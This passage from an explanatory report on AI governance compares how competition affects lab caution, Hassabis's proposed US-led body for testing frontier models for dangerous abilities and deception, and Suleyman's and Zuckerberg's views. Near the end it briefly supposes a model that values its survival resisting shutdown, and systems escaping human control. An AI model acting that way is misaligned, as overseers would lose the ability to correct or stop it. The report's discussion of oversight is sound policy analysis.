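Even a large gap wouldn't prove that owning a platform was the cause. People worried about safety may have preferred to start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI partly over such concerns. Rules also differ between countries, and Alibaba works under Chinese rules that put more weight on content than on catastrophic risks.

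Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. Google was reluctant to release a chatbot in 2022, yet in 2025, when it owned much the same platforms, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The main change between those years was that it had to catch up with OpenAI. Anthropic also pointed to competitors when it weakened its promise to pause. These cases suggest that competition affects caution more than ownership does, though two companies are too few to be sure. If that is right, a rule that applied to all developers would do more to make them careful than any change in who owns them.

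### Hassabis's plan for a body to test frontier models

Demis Hassabis proposed such a rule on July 14, 2026, when he still ran Google DeepMind. He wants the United States to lead a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities firms with their funding and under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

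The leading labs would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. Fortune (2026) adds that the board would include technical experts and people from the open-source community, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission would reportedly supervise the body. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests uncovered a major risk.

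A test required of every developer would put careful developers at less of a disadvantage. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index for three weeks at most, so if Google alone had waited 30 days for outside tests, a competitor might have passed the model's score before its release. If every developer had to wait, their ranking would stay much the same.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nadella praised Hassabis' idea for AI standards, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Nadella called it "important", according to Peers, in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Such broad support is encouraging, but it committed them to little while the tests were voluntary and nobody had decided what would count as failing.

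The plan has several gaps. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body. Access to the US market is a good reason for a company that sells there, but not for one that releases its model's parameters in China for anyone to download. Testing 30 days before release is also too late for risks from internal use. And a body that depends on the labs for money and expertise might become too lenient toward them.

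Google's own conduct is another reason for caution. The institute's reviewers contrasted Hassabis's public warnings with the behavior of his employer, Google, which one reviewer called "largely uncooperative on policy". Google's framework still gives no outsider the power to block a release, though Google could grant that power without waiting for a law.

### Suleyman and Zuckerberg

Mustafa Suleyman set out Microsoft's approach in a November 2025 essay on "humanist superintelligence". He wants AI that surpasses people at valuable work, such as medical diagnosis, but has limited autonomy and stays under human control. The next month, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. That commitment is consistent with the promise in Microsoft's framework. Suleyman's approach is harder to reconcile with MAI-Base-2, a very large general-purpose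 model, although Microsoft could still restrict what products built on the model may do.

Suleyman also objects to work on model welfare, the idea that developers should consider an AI system's interests in case it has any. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that AI might soon seem conscious without being so, and that people would then campaign for its rights. He called research on model welfare premature and dangerous. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he thinks models will become very hard to control if developers teach them that their welfare matters. Anthropic disagrees and, as a precaution, has let some Claude models end abusive conversations.

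Suleyman's concern about control is reasonable, since a model that valued its own survival might resist being shut down. But that concern is about what to teach models, and researchers can study whether a model has experiences without training it to claim that it does or to defend its interests.

Mark Zuckerberg is more worried about a few organizations controlling AI. In his 2024 letter on open source, he argued that publishing models was safer because more people could examine them, and governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop individuals who misused them. Greater computing power helps more against spam than against biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defense may take years to develop. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" that people would direct toward their own goals, but by then he had become more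 cautious about publishing the models behind it.

By July 2026, Zuckerberg was reportedly writing his own memo on regulation. The White House Accord, which he drafted, relies on internal controls and on auditors the companies hire. Hassabis would eventually let an outside body keep a model off the American market, whereas the accord leaves that decision to the developer.
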